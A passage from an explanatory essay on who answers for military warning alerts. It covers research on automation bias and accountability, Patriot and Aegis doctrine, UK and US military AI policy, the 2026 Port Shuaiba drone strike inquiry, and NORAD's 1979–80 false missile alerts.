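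Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, meaning rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgment, and conclude that cadets were as prone to it as the public. The counts do not seem to support this. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, then 44 percent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets who were right 77 percent of the time in practice are unlikely to have rejected so much good advice. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

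Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and they treated the AI and the human analyst much the same. The description made almost no difference to members of the public. Relying on such a description is sensible as long as it is accurate. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and after a software update a watchstander may be relying on tests of a version no longer in use.

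West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot show that it does. People were not randomly assigned to the academy, the cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The public's practice score was also only 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

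The experiment's main limitation for suppressed alerts is that participants always received the advice they were judged on. It tested whether people follow a wrong answer, but not whether they notice a threat that the software fails to mention. Skitka's students were closer to the position of a watchstander whose software hides an alert, and they missed more unannounced events with an automated aid than without one.

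### Patriot and Aegis

Reliance on automation also depends on what an armed force teaches its crews. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compared Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. The two systems have very similar automatic functions. Both can label radar tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile and pick out the threatening ones for a person to engage. In their most automatic mode, both can fire unless an operator stops them.

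The Army tended to trust the Patriot system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, which made sense for ballistic missiles because crews have very little time to decide. But training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating methods. In at least one of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the decision to engage a wrongly identified track. That person was formally in control, but had learned to react quickly and trust the classification. These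 events are more than twenty years old and are weak evidence of how Patriot crews work today.

The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying tracks. Several qualified sailors take part, and they can identify a track by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack might come that weekend.

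The two cases suggest that teaching crews to trust a system and teaching them to doubt it can both lead to disaster. They are weaker evidence about how much doctrine matters, because there were only a few incidents, the crews faced different threats, and the Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes fired and may not reflect what that crew had learned.

The Patriot case shows that an operator can press a confirmation button without checking the software's label. A commander who wants watchstanders to question the labels needs to give them time, other information to compare, and practice with examples in which the software is wrong. If the default mode and the drills discourage questions, the officers who chose them share accountability when someone confirms a wrong label.

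### Who must answer under current rules

Three documents are relevant to who is accountable for these systems: the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023).

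| | Does it cover warning and decision-support systems? | Closest thing to an alert owner |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Yes, if they include AI | A senior officer who oversees AI across a whole organisation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | The commanders and operators who use the weapon |
| Political Declaration | Yes, as military AI | The people who use AI or approve its use, whom states should train |

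#### The United Kingdom

JSP 936 applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it would cover software that ranks fence alarms. It provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. Each major organisation in the ministry had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers are too far from the watch to follow up individual alerts, so a unit's own orders would still need to assign that job to someone.

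Another nominated person in each organisation must make sure staff who work with AI are suitably qualified and experienced. If an untrained watchstander trusted a bad ranking, an inquiry could start with the nominated person. But the ministry's cover note says JSP 936 is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

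The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, other ministry guidance, the AIPH, stresses that AI risks change over a system's life and need continuous management. That principle would apply to an update that changes an effective threshold.

#### The United States

Directive 3000.09 covers software that points out or prioritises targets within a weapon system such as Patriot. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything else that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a network monitor or a radar that only warns people to take cover. The directive assigns duties to commanders, operators and many senior officials, but it makes no one specifically responsible for alerts.

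The directive requires that updates and other changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing go through appropriate tests to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. But its main concern is force against unintended targets, so an update that made a weapon's radar miss more drones without making the weapon fire at the wrong targets might attract less attention.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. CSIS argues that the software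 linking detection to a strike should count as a weapon system. That change would bring more target-ranking software under the directive, but the directive would still not cover a fence alarm.

The memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, including in warning systems. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but not for responding to alerts. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out the silent update in the drone example, but a procurement office could still approve an update without telling the commander who had set the alarm at 0.70.

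#### The Political Declaration

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, and Kahn and colleagues gave the same figure in their West Point study in May 2026. One provision urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision covers more than weapons and applies to an officer who approves a filter, but it does not assign responsibility for an alert to anyone. In May 2025, a United Nations group on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in a provisional text that covers only weapons.

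An American defence official gave a simpler answer in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". An operator can be held responsible for an alert that was on the screen, but if the software hid the alert or ranked it 181st, responsibility has to fall on the chain of command, and neither the directive nor the memorandum specifies which post in that chain is responsible.

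## Whether holding people to account improves their response

Armed forces hold people to account partly in the hope that they will be more careful with the next alert. Watchstanders may take more care if they know they will have to explain what they did, and punishing one of them after a failure may warn the rest. A unit might question every crew at the end of every shift without ever punishing anyone, or it might dismiss a lieutenant who did not know that anyone read the log. Experiments with automated aids have mostly tested what happens when people expect to explain themselves, whereas public arguments after an attack are mostly about punishment.

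### Expecting questions afterwards

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known experiment. Students flew simulated flights with the same kind of fallible aid that Skitka used in her other experiments. The researchers told some of the students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

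| What students expected to justify | Errors, compared with students who expected no questions |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer |
| Accuracy of their decisions | Fewer |
| Speed of response | No clear difference |
| Steering | No clear difference |

So accountability reduced automation bias only when it covered the decisions people made. A student who expects questions about steering has a reason to watch the steering symbol but no new reason to check the gauges. The same could happen on a military watch. If a commander asks only how quickly the crew acknowledged its alerts, the crew will probably acknowledge them quickly, even if nobody checks the radar.

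Results for professional pilots were less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on 25 pilots who flew simulated flights with advanced cockpit automation. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a further analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described a similar pattern in two groups of subjects. The two reports come from the same researchers and may share some data, so they may not be independent confirmations.

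The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Suppose that half the pilots are careful by temperament and check 80 percent of what the automation tells them, while the other half check 40 percent. If the careful pilots are also more likely to say they feel accountable, the feeling will be correlated with fewer errors even if it doesn't prevent any. Flying carefully could also produce the feeling, since a pilot who has just flown a careful flight may be more willing to answer for it.

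The experiment with students suggests that a commander could make people more careful with an order or a warning, but the experiment with pilots does not. The experiment with pilots had only 25 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Professional pilots also expect to answer for their flying without being told, so the researchers may have added little to the accountability they already felt. Watchstanders under military law are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

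The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. An honest watchstander may likewise describe a check that never took place, and an inquiry needs recordings to detect the error.

### Telling people that the decision is theirs

In a later experiment closer to military work, Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies in a simulation. An automated aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Accountability may help most when the equipment is poor, but each combination of conditions had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

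In these experiments a researcher was usually nearby, and people tend to behave better in front of an authority figure, which a night watch often lacks. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, therefore had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in each partner's score, but not in the combined score, which suggests that one partner gained about as much as the other lost. Expecting an interview changed how people treated the machine but did not clearly improve the pair's result. It also did not significantly change how ready people said they were to justify their decisions, which was meant to measure how accountable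 they felt.

Many organisations only remind staff that the final decision is theirs, which is a weaker measure than scheduling an interview. *Check the Box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested such a reminder in a civilian experiment where people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. Participants who had read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but to the researchers' surprise, those who had read about their responsibility did not.

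A reminder of responsibility may fail because it does not tell people what to look for, or because nobody expects to follow it up. The students Skitka studied also gained more from lessons about common errors than from a prompt to verify.

Accountability can also encourage people to follow the software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, reason that managers who must report to someone may expect that person to value an algorithm's objectivity. They also reason that accountability could have the opposite effect, because people who expect scrutiny think harder about an algorithm's flaws. A watchstander faces a similar choice. If the software labels a drone as a bird, a watchstander who accepted the label can say "I followed the system", but one who wrongly overrules the software doesn't have that excuse. To avoid rewarding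 deference to the software, a superior has to ask watchstanders for their reasons when they agree with it as well as when they overrule it.

### Answering for the outcome or for the process

A person can answer for the outcome of a task or for how they did it. In the invented night shift, the private could answer for whether a drone hit the barracks, or for whether he or she watched the screen and phoned the captain about each alert. The private could pass one test and fail the other, because a drone may hit the barracks even if the private does everything right, and the barracks may go unharmed while the private watches a film all night, because no drone came.

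Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability over outcome accountability. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who expected to justify how they reached their judgments made better use of the information they had, while answering only for results brought no comparable benefit. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they decide, do not know what answer their audience wants, and expect questions about their reasoning. People who learn of it only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.

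In the largest experiment, by contrast, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, a ten-month tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their methods, however, shared knowledge that helped other people. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both advantages.

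The conditions the forecasters worked under explain much of this. They answered many questions and regularly found out whether they had been right, so they learned from the outcomes which methods worked. A guard at the hypothetical border fence may never hear a true alarm, so the guard learns very little from good outcomes. Outcome accountability suits people who deal with frequent events, such as the officer who sets an alarm threshold and can count thousands of results. Process accountability makes more sense for the guard.

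It has a weakness too, because people can satisfy it on paper. A guard who answers for completing a checklist may complete it without looking at the camera. The superior has to compare the log with something the guard did not write, such as the video.

Outcomes also distort how people judge a process. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions by doctors and gamblers to students, who rated the same decision as worse when it had turned out badly, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. Investigators of a strike that killed people face a much stronger temptation to judge the decision by its outcome.

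### Punishment and its effect on reporting

Supporters of strict punishment argue that it deters carelessness. Soldiers asleep in a barracks cannot check that the watchstander is awake, so, they say, the armed forces must give the watchstander a strong reason to stay awake. They also argue that the dead and their families are owed justice whether or not anyone learns from it. Tina Marzan, whose husband was among the six soldiers killed at Port Shuaiba, told the Associated Press, "If somebody messed up, those people need to be held responsible" (carried by MPR News, *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership*, 2026).

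The deterrence argument depends on how likely punishment is as well as how harsh. Reviewing research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* that a high chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than a long sentence. At the hypothetical fence, suppose that a guard who skips a check gets into trouble only if the alarm was real. The chance is 1 in 7,301. Three months' confinement is about 129,600 minutes, so the average penalty for each skipped check is

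129,600 / 7,301 ≈ 18 minutes.

A sergeant could achieve the same average of 18 minutes per skipped check by reviewing one alarm in 20 on video and giving six hours' extra duty for each skipped check found. The guard would probably take the sergeant's penalty more seriously, because people easily treat a chance of one in several thousand as no chance at all.

South Korea's experience gives some reason to doubt that severe punishment is enough to prevent failures. Less than a year after the defence ministry took action against 24 people over the Goseong swimmer, soldiers on the same division's front missed the man who climbed the fence heading north. One repeated failure doesn't prove that the punishments had no effect, since nobody knows how many failures there would have been without them, and the division still had weak equipment and too few people.

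#### The case for a just culture

The main alternative is a "just culture", a term that the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An organisation with a just culture protects people who make honest errors and report them, and punishes those who are reckless. Supporters argue that without this protection people hide their mistakes, so commanders learn of a weakness only when it kills someone. Fear of blame could explain why the Korean control-room chief did not report the 2022 fence alarm, although he may have believed that nothing had happened.

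The best evidence that protecting people who report errors increases reporting comes from civilian aviation. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report their errors, kept the reports confidential and barred punishment for reported errors, except in cases of gross negligence. According to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003), the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from events that controllers had not previously reported at all. But reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, a serious type of incident, also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

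Danish controllers had probably been leaving most of these events unreported, since the events themselves are unlikely to have tripled in a year. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from protecting controllers who reported and how much from requiring them to report, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

Supporters of punishment can accept all this and still argue that confidential reports suit near misses that harmed nobody, but that after six deaths the event is no longer hidden and the families want to know who decided what. Supporters can also point out that fellow officers usually decide what counts as an honest error, and may judge the most influential officers most leniently.

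Reason's book offers a partial answer, the "substitution test", in which the investigator asks whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the replacement will make the same mistake. The test works badly if everyone in a unit has got used to ignoring alarms, since it would then excuse all of them. In that case the investigator should apply it one level higher and ask whether another commander would have let the habit develop.

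American military law leaves commanders to find this balance. Simple negligence is enough for a conviction for dereliction, so a watchstander who reports an honest but careless mistake may be admitting to an offence. The watchstander's protection therefore depends on a commander choosing not to press charges. The threat of prosecution can also make inquiries less accurate, as it did after the Black Hawk shootdown.

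A reasonable compromise for alerts would protect people who promptly report their own slips and punish those who falsify a log, switch off an alarm for their own convenience or knowingly leave a post empty. The same rules should apply to senior officers, because a commander who learned that a radar missed many drones and told nobody has behaved more recklessly than a guard who mistook a drone for a bird.

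### Port Shuaiba, 1 March 2026

Port Shuaiba is a seaport south of Kuwait City. As the United States prepared for war with Iran, commanders moved an Army operations centre there from Camp Arifjan, a larger base nearby, to spread out their forces. Most of its soldiers belonged to the 103rd Sustainment Command, a reserve unit from Iowa. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the alarms began that night. The times below come from KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026) and Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

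| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m., 28 February | The first air-attack alarm sounds, and soldiers go to bunkers |
| 7:00 a.m., 1 March | A third alarm sends them back to the bunkers |
| About 9:38 a.m. | A loudspeaker announces the all-clear |
| Just before 10:00 a.m. | An Iranian drone hits the command post |

The drone killed six soldiers and wounded 35 people. No radar had detected it and no alarm sounded, so the watchstanders had no alert to ignore. The decisions open to question were made before the attack: putting the operations centre in a tin-roofed building, choosing the equipment to protect it, and telling the soldiers to come out.

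#### Who gave the all-clear

It is easy to establish when the loudspeaker announcement was made, but hard to establish who was responsible for it. Some soldiers told the Associated Press that higher-ranking officers had pushed for an all-clear, but according to MPR News, their accounts do not show who made the final decision.

The strike does not prove that the all-clear was a mistake. The soldiers had supplies to move and could not stay in bunkers for the whole war, and they had already waited two and a half hours after the third alarm. But giving an all-clear means relying on another alarm to sound if danger returns. As an invented example, suppose there was a 10 percent chance of another drone that morning. The chance of a strike without warning was then 0.5 percent if the radar missed one drone in 20, and 5 percent if it missed half. Whoever gave the all-clear needed some idea of the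 real figures.

That person may also have lacked other information. Many soldiers swore that small quadcopter drones had hovered over the port the night before, apparently watching the site, and some thought the operators were studying how they reacted to warnings. Major Billy Key reported this up the chain of command and knew of no action that followed, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026). If the report never reached the officer behind the all-clear, the fault may lie with whoever was supposed to pass it on. If it did, the officer had good reason to let people out a few at a time.

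#### "Every effort"

Details of the Army's investigation became public in early December 2026, when news organisations obtained a copy of the report. It is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 pages are fully redacted. The investigators wrote that "every effort was made" to prevent injury and death, and that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. In the readable parts, they recommend commending the soldiers for their response and disciplining no one.

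Several sworn statements in the same file conflict with the conclusion.

| Question | Army investigators and officials | Soldiers and other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the port have protection against drones? | Layered defences across Kuwait, with bunkers, blast walls and a loudspeaker alarm at the port | Soldiers tried and failed to get a counter-drone system, which the Army called "not a priority" for the site |
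| Could the building have been stronger? | Every effort was made | A unit asked for overhead cover, and the Army refused because another site had priority |
| Was the port a likely target? | Planners thought Iran was unlikely to attack it | CBS News reported that the unit's leaders saw intelligence in the days before the strike that Iran probably would |

The last entry on the right comes from a letter that Wisconsin senator Tammy Baldwin wrote to the head of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East (Baldwin, 2026). She also wrote that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told her in July that nobody had denied any request for drones or defences. The sworn statements contradict him, unless he meant something narrower by "request". CBS News' *Commander rejected plans to rebase farther from Iran before deadly drone strike* (2026) cites unnamed sources who claim that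 a commander turned down a move to somewhere safer.

Refusing the equipment may have been sensible. If the Army had too few counter-drone systems, another base may have needed them more. In that case, the accurate conclusion would be that commanders protected other places first and accepted more risk at the port, and someone could be asked to defend that choice. The phrase "every effort" hides the choice, so nobody has to defend it.

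By comparison, the military's report on the 2021 suicide bombing at Kabul airport called the attack "not preventable" without undermining the evacuation, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Marines Returned Fire After Suicide Bombing*. Readers may disagree, especially as the investigators had found unguarded routes to the gate. But they have something definite to dispute, because the report states what preventing the attack would have sacrificed.

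#### No discipline and few lessons

According to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), a U.S. official told the Associated Press that the investigators had looked for the facts and circumstances of the attack and not for wrongdoing, which would have required a different kind of investigation. The official added that the Army would have reconsidered its approach if the investigators had found malfeasance. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because investigators who are not looking for wrongdoing are less likely to find any. The absence of recommended discipline is therefore weak evidence that nobody deserved it.

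By the standards of a just culture, an inquiry without punishment can still succeed if it produces candid accounts and a list of things to change. Soldiers did speak candidly, but according to Times Republican's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the investigators offered little analysis of what the Army should improve. Judging by the readable pages, the families have not learned who was responsible, and other bases have learned little about how to decide when to leave a bunker. The blanked-out pages may contain some of this, and Baldwin referred to a separate classified review of the intelligence warnings and the port's defences.

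The result also differs from the aftermath of Tower 22, where four officers faced disciplinary action. One possible reason is that the crew at Tower 22 had an object on its radar screen for four minutes. Nobody at Port Shuaiba had a similar lapse at a screen, and the others who could be blamed were mostly senior.

### What a command can establish about itself

The Army first gave the investigation to a mid-ranking officer in the unit that had been hit. The investigation later passed to a more senior officer at U.S. Army Central, the unit's parent command, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026). The two generals who carried out the move to the port had been following orders from Army Central and Central Command, so Army Central was examining the results of its own orders.

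An inquiry like this can establish a good deal, because its officers know how the systems work, have clearance to see secret records and can order soldiers to give statements. Nobody seriously disputes its timeline or its finding that the radar missed the drone. It is weaker at judging whether the command's own decisions were reasonable, because the investigating officer's career depends partly on the people who made them. CBS News also reported that a Pentagon spokesman said publicly, while the investigation was still under way, that "every possible measure" had protected the troops, so an officer who concluded otherwise would have contradicted the department.

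This makes the conclusion less informative, but doesn't prove it wrong. Suppose that, before any inquiry, there is a 50% chance that a command made a serious mistake. The first two rows below are invented, and the others follow from them.

| | Inquiry by the command itself | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Finds fault when there was a serious mistake | 30% | 80% |
| Finds fault when there was none | 2% | 10% |
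| Chance of a serious mistake if the inquiry clears the command | 42% | 18% |
| Chance of a serious mistake if the inquiry finds fault | 94% | 89% |

For example, the command's own inquiry clears it in 70 percent of cases with a serious mistake and 98 percent of cases without one. If a serious mistake was as likely as not beforehand, being cleared lowers its probability only from 50 percent to about 42 percent (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98)). A finding of fault would have been very convincing, because such an inquiry rarely makes one. Similarly, the sworn statements deserve some extra weight because serving soldiers who criticise their superiors risk their careers. But these soldiers were also wounded or bereaved, and those who had warned about the port have an interest in showing that they were right.

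Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress and asked for an investigation "from an outside source". Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Pat Ryan and other Democrats had already opened their own investigation in July, citing doubts about the Army's objectivity. These Democrats are independent of Army Central but not neutral, since they are political opponents of the administration that started the war. The Defense Department's inspector general could also investigate. That office is outside the chain of command that chose the port, although it is part of the department.

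An outside investigator would need the unredacted file and the power to question Army Central's staff as well as the soldiers at the port. The most useful evidence on the all-clear would be radio and loudspeaker recordings, the operations centre's log if a copy survived the explosion, and whatever Army Central knew about how often its radars missed low-flying drones. Nine months later, those records are more reliable than anyone's memory of who gave the order.

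## Designs that give each alert an owner, a deadline and a review

After an attack, inquiries try to work out who should have acted on an alert. The designers of a warning system can settle much of this beforehand by naming the person who must act, setting a deadline, and having the results checked. North American missile warning is the best-documented example because false alerts in 1979 and 1980 led Congress and the Air Force to investigate it.

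### Conferences that bring in senior people by stages

In 1980 four command posts evaluated missile warnings: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon's, a backup for the Pentagon's post, in Maryland, and one in Nebraska for Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three kinds of conference call the posts could hold about a possible attack.

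| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether the data show a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and begin protecting forces | 4 |
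| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Decide how to respond | 0 |

Handling alerts in stages spares senior people most of the false alarms. Duty officers evaluated about 37 possible threats for each of the four threat assessment conferences. Only one of the four conferences concerned real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had launched in training. One of the missiles seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

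The command posts could also check NORAD's computers. The warning satellites and the newest radars for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four posts directly, as well as through NORAD. If NORAD's display showed missiles and the direct feed showed none, the fault was probably in NORAD's equipment. Data from the other radars reached the other posts only through NORAD, so those posts had nothing to compare it with.

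### The false alert of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack because a simulated attack from a computer test had entered the live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alerting procedures, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

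Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that NORAD's display contradicted the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference ruled the alert false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

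Brown told Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Air Force's review board was less sure of the cause. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure, which might have been a human error, a computer error or both.

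NORAD had seen the danger earlier and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alert, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The test centre was a better remedy than Brown's rule because it does not depend on anyone remembering to give a warning. The case also shows that naming an owner for a risk is not enough if the owner cannot pay for the solution.

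### Two false alerts from one chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display also began to show submarine-launched missiles.

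Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. A separate call for cancelling alerts, used instead of a procedure meant for raising them, would have avoided the flight.

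On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but this is probably a mistake. Hart and Goldwater do not list one, and the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, states that the incident did not reach that level.

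Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD continually tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

NORAD and Strategic Air Command made several changes:

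- Software now checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD's staff got a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that went off whenever an attack warning went out.
- Line checks no longer used the format of an attack warning.
- NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.
- Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed first.

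The first three changes add little delay in a real attack. The last two require a person to make a judgment before the alarm goes out, which prevents some false alerts but can delay a true one.

#### How reassuring the outcome was

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors and stopped any irrevocable response. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, later said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments are defensible, because crews had started their engines but senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack.

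The political scientist Scott Sagan was more critical, arguing that officials had blamed a chip or an operator instead of the design of the warning system, and that the false alerts could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater worried that the controllers, who had dealt well with false data, might have done worse if a real attack had followed while they were still looking for the fault.

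Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier alerts but that "false events have not stopped". The command posts' computers also processed data differently from one another, and the Air Force had resolved only about half of the differences it had known about since 1980. These differences weaken the cross-check between posts, because the software might make the posts disagree even when every part is working.

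### Who manages warning between alerts

NORAD's commander had clear control of the warning system during an attack, but its upkeep was divided among four commands. Strategic Air Command ran the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third ran the Cheyenne Mountain command post, and a fourth developed new equipment. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June alerts, but they recommended putting the resources under one commander. They also wanted to keep judging whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it.

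NORAD took over buying its own computers. But by the early 1990s the Defense Department still had no single manager accountable for the whole upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain systems, according to GAO's *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated*.

A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes analysed after its release, made the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for managing warning. The office controlled the system's design and procedures, partly through review boards and boards that approved changes. Analysts scored theatre warning on ten measures, which are redacted in the public version.

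The instruction also distinguished between kinds of crew error: reporting a launch that never happened, missing a real one, reporting one launch twice, and giving the wrong type of missile. A crew that sent a false report had to cancel it immediately, both by data message and on a conference call. If equipment went down for more than two minutes, the crew had to report the cause and the expected time of repair. If the Missile Warning Center could not join a conference, the crew that had called it took charge.

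These are good rules for accountability because they specify who acts next and give reviewers something to count. But Hayes cautions that later orders may have replaced them. Nobody has published the scores, so readers can't judge from the instruction how well Strategic Command carried out its plan for managing warning.

### What industry requires of an alarm

Refineries and chemical plants define alarms more strictly. Their main American standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and the international version is IEC 62682. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm tells an operator about a fault or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. A signal meant only for an engineer or a manager does not count as an alarm, according to exida's *Alarm Management*.

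According to ISA (2016), before adding an alarm, staff must record its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and what the operator should do. If they cannot name an action, they should log the signal instead of making it an alarm. At a military base, an unidentified object heading for the barracks would trigger an alarm, and the operator would respond by sounding the take-cover signal. A slightly warm radar cabinet would be logged for the technician.

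The operator also needs enough time to respond before the situation gets worse, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. An alarm that leaves no time to act should trigger an automatic response instead. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) has sections on response times, shift changes, floods of alarms and audits.

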